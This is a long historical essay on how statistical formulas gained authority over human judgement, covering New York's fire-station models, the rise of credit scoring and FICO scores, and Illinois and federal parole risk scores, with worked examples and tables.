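Accuracy does not seem to have been enough to give formulas authority. Grove and Meehl complained in 1996 that most professionals still relied on their own judgement after 66 years of consistent findings in the formulas' favour, and doctors left accurate diagnostic programs unused. In 1986 Meehl had blamed this resistance on ignorance, fear of losing work, professional pride and a feeling that using equations treats people as objects. He did not think this last feeling excused anyone who charged a patient or the taxpayer more for a worse prediction.

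Dawes tells three stories that bear on this question more directly than his correlations do. In one, a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor, Michigan, tried a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis. As far as Dawes knew, no one had ever found a clinician who did better, but the hospital dropped the formula because it made "obvious errors". Staff could see the formula's mistakes but probably had no comparable record of their own.

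In 1970 Dawes suggested that a committee at the University of Oregon use a points system to divide fellowship cuts among departments. Colleagues told him that human judgement could not be systematised. Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it realised that it could not defend cuts based on intuition. No new evidence of accuracy had appeared in the meantime. The committee had come under the kind of pressure Porter describes.

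In the third story, the Denver police chief wanted a new bullet in 1974 that would more reliably stop a person from shooting back. Civil liberties and minority groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and had ballistics experts rate each bullet for stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree which of these mattered most, so the researchers weighted them equally. The bullet chosen this way did better than the old one on all three counts, and the city council and the other parties accepted it. The equal weights gave the sum authority because they favoured neither side; they could not be accurate, since there was no correct answer about how much an injury should count.

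### The prestige of method

Some historians argue that formulas also gained authority because educated people changed their idea of good reasoning. In *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), Paul Erickson and five other historians, including Daston, describe how American social scientists in the Cold War came to equate rationality with following formal rules. Older ideas of reason had included the judgement needed to decide when a rule applies. The new ideal was a procedure that gives the same answer whoever carries it out, and preferably the best possible answer. The military paid for much of this work. The US Air Force, for example, tried to plan its operations by linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources. The planners committed themselves to the method before they could fully use it. Their problems were too large for their computers to solve, so they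 had to settle for cruder calculations.

Mamo (2011), in *Post-Industrial Engineering*, traces artificial intelligence partly to attempts to automate routine decisions in large organisations. On this account, it grew out of the concerns of office managers as much as those of scientists.

In *The Irrational Decision* (2026), the computer scientist Benjamin Recht argues that a useful tool has been overextended, according to Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational*, a sympathetic review from a magazine that helped to host the book's launch. An early exercise in optimisation looked for the cheapest adequate diet and found one of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans that cost less than $40 a year. The diet met every stated requirement, but few people would want to eat it. Recht would keep such methods for problems with a clear, measurable and stable goal that the people affected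 accept. He also discusses Meehl, and Bultheel (2026), in a review also titled *The Irrational Decision*, reports Recht's conclusion that people cannot optimise when they cannot agree on a single goal or cannot put a number on it.

Kun (2026) accepts much of this but calls computing "a sideshow" in the book. He writes that nearly all the failures Recht describes could have happened with pencil and paper, and that there are few present-day examples of automated decisions. The first criticism does little to weaken the historians' case, since a cardboard scorecard needs no computer either. Kun also finds no evidence in the book of a direct link between the people who dreamed of computerised utopias and the economists and medical boards who later used the language of rationality, and this objection is harder to answer. Without that link, prestige may have influenced many decisions, but it has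 been shown to have caused only a few.

Research on pattern recognition, the ancestor of today's machine learning, provides more detailed evidence. In *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, Mendon-Plasek (2020) asks why engineers came to prefer machines that learn to judge from examples. In 1955 Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen, who worked at a military research laboratory, published their attempts to make a computer tell printed As from Os. They used labelled images to search for measurements that separated the two letters, without defining an A. The approach suited problems that nobody understood well enough to write rules for. It also seemed to have no limits, because a machine that could copy one human classification might copy any other, including social ones.

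Performance alone can hardly explain the appeal of machine learning. In the late 1960s a system built by a team at the Stanford Research Institute correctly read 80 per cent of handwritten characters from people whose writing it had not been trained on. John Munson, who led the work, knew that such figures depended heavily on how each laboratory had prepared its data, so researchers could not say whose system was better. Mendon-Plasek links the turn to formal theories of learning partly to this problem and partly to the researchers' wish for a recognised discipline with its own conferences, jobs and funding. One contributor to a 1968 conference said that no customer had ever asked for a machine that taught itself to read. Accuracy still mattered, since people came to trust a system when it did one narrow task reliably. But the researchers of the 1960s wanted to mechanise judgement in general,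 which went far beyond anything they had measured.

### New York's fire stations

New York City's fire models gave this style of analysis power over public safety. In 1968, when fire alarms were rising steeply and money was short, Mayor John Lindsay's administration brought in the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work for the Air Force. RAND's staff were to advise how many fire companies the city needed and where to put them. The fire chief, John O'Hagan, also wanted the analysis.

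They would ideally have calculated how many deaths and how much damage each arrangement would prevent. But they had no reliable way to connect a station's location with such losses, which also depend on the building, the cause of the fire and how soon someone reports it. They used response time instead, because they could measure it and because an earlier arrival should generally help. Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum found a simple rule for the distance that an engine has to travel:

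average distance = *k* × √(*A* ÷ *n*)

Here *A* is the area of the district, *n* is the number of companies free to respond, and *k* is a constant that depends on the layout of the streets. Losing one company raises the average distance by about 15 per cent in a district with four free companies, but by about 3 per cent in a district of the same size with 16. Closures therefore seem to do the least harm where stations are close together, and in New York these were often dense, poor districts with many fires.

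The result also depends on how many companies the analyst counts as free. Suppose eight of the 16 companies are usually out at fires. Closing one then leaves seven free instead of eight, and the average distance rises by about 7 per cent, twice the increase when all 16 are free. The rule allows for busy companies, but an analyst who assumes every company is free will underestimate the harm from a closure where fires are most frequent.

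From 1972 the city closed some fire companies and moved others, with further cuts in the fiscal crisis of 1975. The losses included companies in the South Bronx and other poor areas that already had many fires. In *A Plague on Your Houses* (1998), Deborah and Rodrick Wallace argue that the models made the withdrawal of services from poor Black and Latino neighbourhoods look scientific, and that the fires which followed drove people from their homes and spread disease. The journalist Joe Flood, in *The Fires* (2010), finds good intentions but bad analysis. He criticises the travel-time data and the choice of response time as the measure. He also describes political interference, saying that O'Hagan pressed the analysts when he disliked their results and that influential neighbourhoods kept companies the models would have closed.

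Linda Green and Kolesar, who had helped to build the models, give a very different account in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (2004). They present emergency services as a field in which mathematical models changed practice, and New York as the source of methods that other cities took up. Some of that work is hard to fault, such as a procedure for moving idle companies into districts that a large fire had left uncovered, which dispatchers struggled to do well under pressure. But the models' adoption by other cities is evidence of their influence, and little evidence of whether the closures were safe.

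The Wallaces' larger claim is also hard to prove, because the effect of the closures is difficult to separate from other things happening at the same time. Landlords were abandoning buildings, some owners and tenants set fires, and the city was cutting other services. For the question of authority, it matters more that the city acted without knowing what effect the closures would have. A resident who thought a closure was dangerous had to argue against an average travel time, with no model of her own. When the city closed Engine Company 212 in Brooklyn in 1975, local people occupied the firehouse and eventually got the company back through political pressure, without having to refute the equations.

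Better prediction should help a formula win authority most where outcomes soon become known and the person who chooses the formula suffers from its mistakes. The fire department met neither condition, since it could not trace a particular death to a closed station and residents faced the danger. Lenders met both, because they learn within months who has stopped paying and lose money each time, but they still resisted scorecards for thirty years.

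## How did the credit score displace the loan officer?

Fair, Isaac & Company, a small Californian firm, spent much of those thirty years trying to change lenders' minds. William Fair and Earl Isaac founded it in 1956 with about $2,400. Both came from the Stanford Research Institute and practised operations research, a field that began with scientists advising military commanders in the Second World War. Their first scientific employee, Earl Follett, suggested they work on how lenders choose borrowers. They wrote to fifty of the country's largest consumer lenders to explain the idea, and one replied.

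The reply came from a Missouri subsidiary of American Investment, then the fourth-largest finance company in the United States. Poon recounts that by 1958 Fair, Isaac had installed the first two commercial scorecards there, one for the St. Louis area and one for Louisiana, whose borrowers the firm treated as a separate population. By 1969, seven regional scorecards covered American Investment's 800 offices. Other customers came slowly, and scoring did not bring Fair, Isaac much revenue until the 1970s.

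### Making a scorecard by hand

Fair, Isaac first called its product an "odds quoter". It was meant for clerks in small-town loan offices who had no calculators or training in statistics. They could add reliably but made mistakes when multiplying, so the analysts chose a kind of model that needed only addition and kept it to ten or twelve questions where they could.

The data were on handwritten ledger cards in the lenders' branches. Analysts drove from one shopping centre to the next, pulled files out of storage and photographed them page by page. Larry Rosenberger, who later ran the company, made his first trip in 1974. When a camera broke, he carried on alone while his colleague looked for a repair shop, and he reflected that he had gone to school for nineteen years to take pictures of ledger cards. The analysts posted the film to California and didn't know whether they had a usable sample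 until it was developed.

Women working at home then turned the files into numerical codes. The firm kept a list of about 200 of them, many married to men at a nearby air force base, and paid between seven and twenty cents a file. A woman who met the target of ten files an hour earned between 70 cents and $2 an hour. Managers regarded the work as routine, but every lender recorded payments in its own way and the women had to decide what the entries meant. "They didn't just say he's been three times thirty days late in nice English," one of them told Poon.

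### What the sample left out

The analysts had to settle more than lenders' disagreement over what counted as a bad account. They compared what the lender knew when someone applied with how the loan had turned out later, and they had to choose how much later. An account that looks good after twelve months may fail in the fifteenth. If the analysts waited longer, they caught more of these failures, but their sample then described people who had borrowed in an earlier economy. They also sampled only a few branches and relied on the lender's managers to tell them which ones were typical.

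The files also left out everyone the lender had turned away. As the sociologist Rona-Tas explains in *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination*, a clerk needs to know how applicants will behave, but a scorecard is built from the records of applicants somebody had already approved. Suppose a manager refused most people without a bank account but made exceptions for a few who impressed him in other ways. If those few repaid, the records would make the lack of a bank account look harmless.

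Statisticians have tried to correct for the missing cases, but Rona-Tas finds no real solution. A lender could approve everyone for a few months and see who repaid, but that would be expensive, and different people would apply once they knew nobody was checking.

### A worked example

A hypothetical scorecard has four questions and a cutoff of 95. Anna moved to town eight months ago for a better-paid job. Ben has had the same job and address for six years but has no bank account.

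| Question | Possible points | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in present job | under 2: 10; 2 or more: 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Years at present address | under 2: 15; 2 or more: 35 | 15 | 35 |
| Bank account | no: 5; yes: 40 | 40 | 5 |
| Owes money to a finance company | yes: 0; no: 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | | 90 | 95 |

The clerk lends to Ben but refuses Anna, whose credit score is 40 points lower because she moved house. A credit manager might have counted the move in her favour.

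The lender sets the cutoff by comparing what it earns on a good loan with what it loses on a bad one. If a good loan earns $50 and a bad one loses $500, the lender breaks even when ten borrowers repay for each one who does not, or at odds of 10 to 1. If 95 points correspond to those odds and every 20 points double them, Anna's odds are about 8.4 to 1. Roughly 89 in 100 people with her total would repay, so the lender refuses her even though it expects her to repay. If the loss on a bad loan rose to $1,000, the break-even odds would be 20 to 1 and the cutoff would rise to 115, so the lender would also refuse Ben, even though his answers had not changed.

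Doubling the odds every 20 points was a regular feature of Fair, Isaac's cards. On one scale from the 1970s, Poon reports, a score of 200 to 219 meant odds of 10 to 1, and a score of 220 to 239 meant 20 to 1. Modern scorecards express the same idea in a formula:

score = *offset* + (*PDO* ÷ ln 2) × ln(*odds*)

*PDO* is the number of points that doubles the odds, ln is the natural logarithm, and the *offset* fixes where the scale starts. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a characteristic that doubles the odds always adds the same number of points, and a clerk can work out a score using only addition.

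Suppose that a score of 600 means odds of 30 to 1 and that every 20 points double the odds. The offset is then about 502. A score of 640 is two doublings above 600, so it means odds of 120 to 1. The expected share of bad loans falls from 1 in 31 at 600 to 1 in 121 at 640. How much a 20-point gain reduces risk depends on the starting score. Moving from 580 to 600 cuts the share of bad loans by about three percentage points, while moving from 620 to 640 cuts it by less than one.

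### Why credit managers held out

Lenders had practical reasons to hesitate before buying a scorecard, which cost around $32,000. State laws limited what finance companies could charge on small loans, so their profits depended on low operating costs. In Poon's account, they worried more about those costs than about predicting default. Fair, Isaac eventually addressed this concern by arranging some scorecards so that a strong applicant could reach the cutoff before the clerk had to buy a credit report, which cost two or three dollars. One analyst told Poon that these savings sometimes paid for the whole project.

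Credit managers also thought that a good loan depended partly on what the lender did after deciding to lend, such as how it set the terms, when it sent the bills and how soon it telephoned about a missed payment. A Salt Lake City banker told a trade meeting in 1955 that a loan had to run long enough to suit the borrower's earnings and had to serve a constructive purpose. Early scorecards included none of these factors. They could still work, because each was fitted to one lender's records and that lender would go on treating its borrowers much as before.

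In his book *Creditworthy* (2017) and the essay *The End of Judgment*, Lauer stresses the managers' professional standing. Retail credit managers had been organised as a profession since the early twentieth century and claimed to be skilled at judging character. A scorecard replaced that skill with a total, and the managers could not examine how it was derived. This explanation is compatible with the one based on cost, since a manager who trusted his own judgement would see little reason to spend $32,000 on a substitute.

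Senior executives had more to gain. Before scorecards, a head office that wanted fewer losses could do little more than tell its branches to be careful, and each branch interpreted the instruction differently. With a scorecard, it could raise the cutoff everywhere on the same day. Fair, Isaac suggested starting either by making as many loans as before with fewer defaults or by making more loans at the same default rate. Executives also worried about depending on individuals. A bank vice-president from Scranton, Pennsylvania, complained in 1957 that many banks kept all their credit information in the head of one loan officer, who might suddenly fall ill.

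Large retail chains such as Montgomery Ward adopted credit scoring before most banks did. They had already computerised their billing, and Rona-Tas adds that their customers often would not wait days for a credit decision. So the demand for scorecards came mainly from senior managers in large organisations, and the staff below them lost discretion over lending.

### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act

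In 1974 Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which made it illegal to refuse credit because of a person's sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and receipt of public assistance. Lenders that used scorecards opposed the longer list. Bill Fair thought an analyst should be free to use any fact that improved the prediction, including race and sex, because accurate scores would make loans cheaper. He argued that if politicians wanted a different mix of borrowers, they should order it openly and leave the scorecards alone. Congress did not accept this and applied the same bans to scorecards and loan officers.

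Fair, Isaac gained customers even though it lost the argument. The Federal Reserve's Regulation B, which implemented the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognised a class of scoring systems that were "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". To qualify, a system had to be built by accepted statistical methods from samples of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, and the lender had to recheck it periodically. The rule treated every other method as "judgmental". Qualifying systems could award points for age, as long as they did not mark down older applicants, whereas a loan officer could not use age so directly.

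Under the regulation, scoring gave lenders evidence against charges of discrimination. A bank could produce its scorecard and show that it had applied the same points to everyone, but it could seldom reconstruct why a loan officer had disliked an applicant. However, Poon shows that the law treated a scorecard as just as capable of illegal discrimination as a person, and that regulators could also look at a scorecard's effects. Rona-Tas's claim that the regulation made banks "litigation-proof" against such charges if they used scoring properly is therefore too strong.

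In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on scoring that told banks its examiners would "focus particularly on overrides". An officer who followed the score would not have to explain herself, but one who made an exception for an applicant like Anna might have to defend it to an examiner. This scrutiny was a reasonable way to catch favouritism, but it also made it safer for an officer to follow a score she thought was wrong.

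Scholars disagree about how far the state was responsible for the shift to scoring. In *'Lending by Numbers'* (2007), the sociologist Donncha Marron argued that the legislation gave scoring official approval. Poon objects that he relied on the text of the act and the regulation. She read the hearings and reports behind them and found that a national commission had praised scoring in 1972 but declined to recommend making it mandatory, because small firms could not afford it. Her evidence is better on what legislators intended, but Marron's description is still close to the result, since a rule can favour a method without requiring it.

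The 1974 act was probably not the only reason credit scoring spread quickly afterward. Computers were also getting cheaper, and banks wanted to issue more credit cards. The amounts lent on a card were too small to pay for a long investigation of each applicant. It is hard to tell how fast scoring would have spread without the act.

The bans did not make scoring neutral in its results either. Bob Sanderson, a former Fair, Isaac employee, told Poon that a less privileged group will have a high rejection rate because its members score lower. Rona-Tas objects more sharply that scoring penalises people who would have repaid, because others like them did not. When it wrote the law, Congress protected the groups that had political influence, and renters, for example, were not among them.

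### From one lender's customers to everyone

An early scorecard estimated an applicant's odds of repaying one particular lender. Another lender, with different customers and ways of collecting debts, would have needed a different scorecard and might have given the same applicant different odds.

This began to change in the late 1970s, when Fair, Isaac built a scorecard called PreScore entirely from the files of credit bureaus, firms that collect records of borrowing and repayment from many lenders. Banks wanted to post unsolicited credit card offers, and had been excluding anyone who failed any item on a list of requirements. PreScore let strengths in a person's file make up for a weakness, and banks could apply it to people they had never dealt with.

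Fair, Isaac at first made a separate PreScore for each bank. Customers then asked for a general version, built from a sample of the bureau's own files. The firm had always held that a good scorecard had to be fitted to one lender, so it resisted before agreeing. Lenders that were too small or too new to have useful records could now buy scores, and Fair, Isaac could charge for each use. Its revenue later grew from $25 million to $250 million in less than ten years.

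Management Decision Systems, a rival of Fair, Isaac, was the first to sell scores through the bureaus. By 1991 Fair, Isaac had a scorecard in each of the three national bureaus, helped by large banks that already knew its products. When one bureau, TRW, tried to back out of negotiations, its clients threatened to take their business elsewhere. The three scorecards used different data and different formulas, but Fair, Isaac put them on one scale so that a given number meant the same odds at every bureau. The resulting scores became known as FICO scores.

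Poon argues that this common scale changed how people understood credit risk. With an early scorecard, the risk plainly depended on the lender as well as the borrower. Someone paid in the middle of the month might find one company's billing date easier to meet than another's, and polite telephone calls might work where stern letters failed. Once every lender could see nearly the same number for the same person, creditworthiness came to look like a fixed quality of the borrower, and any differences among her three scores looked like measurement errors.

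She is right that the bureau score leaves out the lender's part in whether a loan succeeds. But banks with quite different practices would not have kept buying the score if it had failed to rank their borrowers, so some of the risk must depend on the borrower. Large lenders also kept their own scorecards and recalculated what a bureau score meant for their customers. Lenders without the resources to do this were the most likely to use the score unadjusted. How much a lender relies on a bureau's score can also matter in law, as it did in a 2023 European ruling on the German bureau SCHUFA.

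### Freddie Mac and the mortgage

Mortgage lenders were late to adopt scoring. Many of them sell their loans soon after making them, and one of the largest buyers is Freddie Mac, a company chartered by Congress that packages mortgages for investors. In July 1995, Freddie Mac wrote to lenders recommending that they use credit scores. It advised them to do only a basic review for scores above 660 and a fuller review for scores between 620 and 660. For scores below 620, it advised them to be cautious and look for strong reasons to approve the loan.

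Under the letter, a lender could still make a loan to someone with a score of 600 if it disagreed with the score, but it would have to justify that loan to a buyer. Otherwise, it might have to keep the loan and bear the risk for decades. Freddie Mac and its competitor Fannie Mae also built scores into the software that lenders used to find out whether the two companies would buy a loan. Scoring had begun as advice, but in practice it became a condition of selling most mortgages. Rona-Tas writes that mortgages have required credit scoring ever since.

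He also doubts that mortgage lenders needed credit scoring. A lender can sell the house if the borrower stops paying, so in his view its main risk comes from falling house prices, which no borrower's score predicts. The objection has some force, but he understates the cost of repossessing and selling a house, which gives lenders a good reason to avoid defaults even when prices are steady.

In her later work on mortgages, Poon argues that the scores also helped create a market in subprime loans. Lenders had used scores to decide whom to refuse, but now they could use them to decide how much more to charge, and bond rating agencies could use the same numbers to assess packages of loans. Mortgage brokers told disappointed buyers that FICO was to blame. After California passed a disclosure law in 2000 and Congress seemed likely to follow, Fair, Isaac began selling people their own scores.

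### Did lenders choose better borrowers?

Rona-Tas found surprisingly little direct evidence from lending for Fair, Isaac's long-standing claim that scoring was more accurate than human judgement. Much of the research came from the company itself, and a frequently cited 1979 article acknowledged that nobody had compared the two methods under controlled conditions. Some studies showed that people who got loans through an override often failed to repay, but these studies compared them with the average borrower. The fair comparison was with borrowers who had only just passed the cutoff. Rona-Tas concludes that lower costs, speed, managers' control over their staff and legal cover did more than accuracy to spread the technology.

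He also tested three statistical methods on 1,225 British borrowers, of whom 902 had repaid and 323 had not.

| Method | Share of good borrowers classed as bad | Share of bad borrowers classed as good | All borrowers classed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant analysis | 35% | 42% | 63.3% |
| Linear regression | 2% | 93% | 74.4% |
| Logistic regression | 3% | 89% | 74.5% |

These figures look poor, since calling every borrower good would have been right 73.6 per cent of the time. But the table is better evidence of how much depends on the cutoff than of how well scores rank people. The two regressions counted everyone with a better-than-even chance of repaying as good, and a lender would not normally lend to all of them. Ordinary discriminant analysis and linear regression rank people in the same order when there are only two groups and the facts used are the same, so the difference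 between those two rows almost certainly comes from where each method drew the line between good and bad. Rona-Tas instead takes the table to show that the choice of method is arbitrary and has large consequences for applicants.

Later studies give scoring stronger support. *The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending* (Liran Einav, Mark Jenkins and Jonathan Levin, 2013) examines a large American car-finance company before and after it adopted automated scoring. Profits rose by roughly $1,000 a loan, about half from screening out risky borrowers and the rest from offering larger loans to safer ones. Profits also became more similar across dealerships, which suggests the score made up for weak local judgement at some of them.

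In *Rise of the Machines*, Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams (2025) used an experiment that randomly assigned car loan applications to either a person or an algorithm. This avoided a problem with before-and-after comparisons, which can pick up other changes at the company. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit and had a default rate 6.8 per cent lower. Its advantage was greatest on complicated loans, where human experience might have been expected to matter most. This is much better evidence than lenders had when they adopted scoring, though it concerns only one kind of loan, and a lender's profit comes partly from the interest its borrowers pay.

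Evidence on access is more mixed. In *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending*, Freddie Mac's researchers Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn (2002) reported that its software predicted default better than human underwriters did and approved more applicants, especially from groups that lenders had served badly, though Freddie Mac had an interest in that finding. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo (2025) examined recent mortgage applications and the recommendations the government-backed systems had made on them. After allowing for scores, debts and other recorded risks, they found that minority applicants were refused only one or two percentage points more often than white applicants. The recorded risks accounted for most of the overall gap in refusals. Minority applicants had lower scores on average, and software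 that ignored race recommended them less often, so taking discretion away from loan officers could remove little of that gap.

### Local knowledge and other uses

These comparisons measure how a lender's loans perform overall, not whether anyone considers the explanation of an applicant like Anna. Defenders of scoring argue that an analyst could add a question about any reason a person can put into words, such as why an applicant had moved, if enough past files recorded the answer. But some reasons are too rare for that, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, and others are too expensive for the lender to check. Rona-Tas notes that lenders hardly ever ask about health, even in countries where they may, because verifying the answers would cost too much.

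An applicant also has difficulty learning from a refusal. The law entitles her to reasons, but she can see from a reason such as "too short a time at present address" only where she lost points, not why moving makes her a worse risk. If the bureau's file is wrong, she generally has to notice the mistake and dispute it before anyone investigates. In a study the US Federal Trade Commission reported in 2012, about 1,000 people checked their files with help. One in five had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute, and about one in twenty had a correction large enough that they might have been offered a cheaper loan.

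People can now lose more than a loan because of such errors. Fair, Isaac tried early on to apply its methods in other fields. It helped the tax authorities choose whom to audit and the cosmetics company Avon choose its saleswomen. A former employee recalled that a project to select students failed because the universities could not define a successful student. In each case the analysts at least looked for an outcome that suited the new purpose.

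Other organisations have since used records of borrowing to judge people who are not asking to borrow. Rona-Tas called this "off-label" use, after prescribing a medicine for a condition it was not approved to treat. American landlords look at credit scores, many car insurers set premiums with scores built from the same files, and some employers read applicants' credit reports, though not their scores. Insurers can check their scores against claims, but employers who reject people over old debts usually have no comparable record showing that such people do the job worse.

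## Do parole boards and judges follow risk scores?

Illinois began scoring prisoners in 1933, 25 years before Fair, Isaac installed its first scorecards. The scores grew out of a scandal over *parole*, the supervised release of prisoners before the end of their sentences. In 1926 prisoners killed a deputy warden during an escape, and police who searched his office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) recounts how critics called for the state to reform or abolish parole, and how the governor appointed a commission of independent experts to limit the damage.

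Illinois judges imposed indeterminate sentences, so the parole board largely decided how long each prisoner served, and it could abuse that power. The commission included Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago. In its 1928 report, he proposed giving the board a score that summarized how similar prisoners had behaved after release.

### Burgess's 21 factors

*Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) describes Burgess's method. Burgess took the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons and sorted them by 21 factors, such as type of offence, number of associates, work record and age. He then worked out the parole violation rate for each category. A prisoner got one point for every category he belonged to that had a lower violation rate than the whole group.

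Suppose that 28 per cent of all the men broke parole and that a prisoner called Carl applies for release. The categories below are the kind Burgess used, but the rates are invented.

| Fact about Carl | Violation rate of similar men | Points |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier criminal record | 20% | 1 |
| Regular work before his arrest | 15% | 1 |
| Two associates in the offence | 25% | 1 |
| Unmarried | 29% | 0 |
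| Lived in a rooming-house district | 38% | 0 |
| No recommendation of leniency from judge or prosecutor | 31% | 0 |
| Fifteen other factors | | 7 |
| Total | | 10 |

Carl loses a whole point for being unmarried, although unmarried men did only slightly worse than average. Burgess gave every factor equal weight, as Dawes later did in his formulas. The next table gives the actual violation rates for 1,000 of Burgess's men.

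| Favourable factors | Men | Broke parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

About 34 in 100 men with Carl's total broke parole. If he had lived in a different district and the prosecutor had recommended leniency, he would have had 12 points, and 15 in 100 men with that total broke parole. Neither his district nor the prosecutor's recommendation had anything to do with how he behaved in prison.

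The table separates the best risks from the worst very well, but it is much less useful for predicting what one man will do. A board that expected all 1,000 men to succeed would have been wrong about 285 times. If it had expected everyone with six points or fewer to fail, it would have been wrong about 243 times, or 15 per cent fewer errors. Schuessler reports that the sociologists Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan checked 22 published tables and found a similar average reduction of 16 per cent. Most prisoners had scores close to the middle, where a forecast of failure was seldom justified.

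Burgess also compared the score with the judgement of three prison psychiatrists, who were slightly better at predicting which men would succeed and much worse at predicting which would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the score covered everyone. Supporters of formulas count this mixed result in the score's favour.

### What the factors took for granted

Several of the facts Burgess recorded about each man were matters of opinion. Each man had a "social type", such as hobo, ne'er-do-well or gangster, a "criminal type", a mental age and a psychiatrist's description of his personality. Burgess also recorded each man's race or nationality and the kind of neighbourhood he came from, and his notes include "negro neighborhoods" as a category.

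Stevenson and Cox connect such categories with eugenic criminology, the belief that crime comes mostly from people with inborn defects and that the state should confine them, partly to stop them having children. Hornell Hart, who first proposed a parole score in 1923, shared the eugenic beliefs of his father, a reformer who wanted to hold "defective delinquents" permanently in colonies. Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, a married couple at Harvard who built rival scores, wanted life imprisonment for the women who scored worst. In 1952 they took out a full-page newspaper advertisement announcing that future murderers could be spotted in kindergarten.

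The case against Burgess is less direct. He belonged to a school of sociologists known for explaining crime by poverty and disorder in city neighbourhoods, and he wrote that most prisoners were neither hardened criminals nor innocents led astray. Stevenson and Cox note that he was a member of the American Eugenics Society, but the membership list they cite dates from 1956. A textbook he co-wrote in the 1920s is better evidence, since it praised a leading eugenicist and quoted his advice on who should marry whom.

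The score itself may be the best evidence, because nearly all its factors were settled by the time of sentencing. Stevenson and Cox find only one, a man's punishment record in prison, that could show whether he had reformed. They conclude that the score treated criminality as a more or less fixed trait. That describes the score fairly, though Burgess may have left out signs of reform because the files did not contain them.

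They also say that these origins do not settle whether courts should use risk scores today, and that a judge's intuition about risk could rest on the same assumptions. They worry that people may read a statistical risk as a character flaw. For example, a starving person left alone with someone else's sandwich is at high risk of stealing it, but the sensible response is to feed him.

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues in *Against Prediction* (2007) that if officials pay more attention to people with high risk scores, they will catch more of the offences those people commit. Those offences enter the records, and the next score makes the same group look riskier still, even if its members behave no worse than anyone else. Harcourt calls this a ratchet. He also argues that concentrating on one group can increase crime overall if its members are harder to deter than the people officials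 now watch less closely.

Illinois parole records show how risk scores could start to reinforce themselves. In a table for men paroled between 1940 and 1945, 75 per cent of the highest-risk group violated parole. Only 13 per cent of the group committed a new crime, while 62 per cent broke the rules of their supervision without committing one. Ohlin, an actuary for the state, took a high rate of such minor violations among the highest-risk men as a sign that parole officers were watching them closely. The next table would then include the extra violations the officers had found.

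### How Illinois used the scores

Each of the state's main prisons employed a sociologist-actuary, often a former student of Burgess, to prepare a report for the parole board on every applicant. Ohlin described these reports in 1951. The front page listed the prisoner's factors, by then reduced from 21 to 12, along with his score and the percentage of similar men who had broken parole. The next several pages covered his crime, family, work and plans.

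The board did not have to follow the score. In one case, which Ohlin disguised, a man serving life for murder had a parole hearing in May 1942. His score was in the best band, where only 3 per cent of men broke parole. The board released him in 1943. Ohlin called the violation rate one of several "guiding facts", and compared the board to an insurance underwriter who looks at a life table and then considers the applicant.

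It is hard to know how much the scores changed the board's decisions. Ohlin wrote that members often said the reports gave them confidence, but he had an interest in believing this. Violation rates fell from 57 per cent for men paroled in 1926 to 26 per cent in 1943, and in a study published in 1937 Burgess gave the scores some of the credit for the decline up to then. But the rates fell by similar proportions in nearly every score group. If the board had only been releasing more men with good scores, the rate within each group would have stayed the same. Most of the decline therefore probably came from something else, such as changes in supervision or in the number of jobs.

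No state besides Illinois adopted a parole score until the 1960s. Schuessler attributed this to a mix of political, legal, economic and ideological circumstances, which explains little. Illinois had trained staff from the University of Chicago, while other states often lacked both trained staff and adequate records. Ohlin thought a state needed at least 1,000 past cases to build a reliable table, which would take a small state years to collect. Tables also went out of date. When Michael Hakeem tested Illinois's 1938 table on 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, he found that it consistently predicted too many violations.

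The scores also did not protect the board from criticism. *The Misuse of Parole Authority* (1935), an editorial in the German-language Chicago newspaper *Abendpost*, praised an investigation of the Illinois system that began after two parolees murdered a watchman at a golf club. Burgess (1936) told the American Prison Association that newspapers always mentioned a man's parole when police arrested him. Porter's argument about distrust explains why Illinois turned to a formula after the scandal. But parole boards elsewhere were also distrusted, and they could see that a formula had not won Illinois much trust.

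### Federal guidelines

The US Board of Parole made its score harder to ignore. By the early 1970s, prisoners and their lawyers were complaining that the board gave no proper reasons for its decisions and treated similar cases differently. Working with the researchers Don Gottfredson and Leslie Wilkins, the board developed the Salient Factor Score, which awarded up to 11 points for facts such as having no earlier convictions, no history of heroin dependence and a recent job. A grid combined this score with the seriousness of the offence to give the range of months a prisoner would normally serve.

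Federal parole officials could depart from the range, but they had to explain why. The Parole Commission and Reorganization Act of 1976 made this a legal duty, requiring good cause and specific written reasons. A prisoner could then appeal against the official's justification. In Illinois, the score had been one fact among many, and a parole board member who disagreed with it did not have to say so.

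This gave prisoners some protection, because the board could no longer hold someone far beyond the usual time without explanation. It also changed what a prisoner had to prove to get out sooner. He had to show that his case was exceptional, and showing that he had reformed was not enough if most people with his score and offence could say the same. Congress abolished federal parole for crimes committed from November 1987, but by 2004 most of the states that still had parole were using some kind of prediction instrument. Adoption had been slow. Wenk (1979) noted in *The Diagnostic Parole Prediction Index* that people working in criminal justice still relied on their own estimates more often than on tables.

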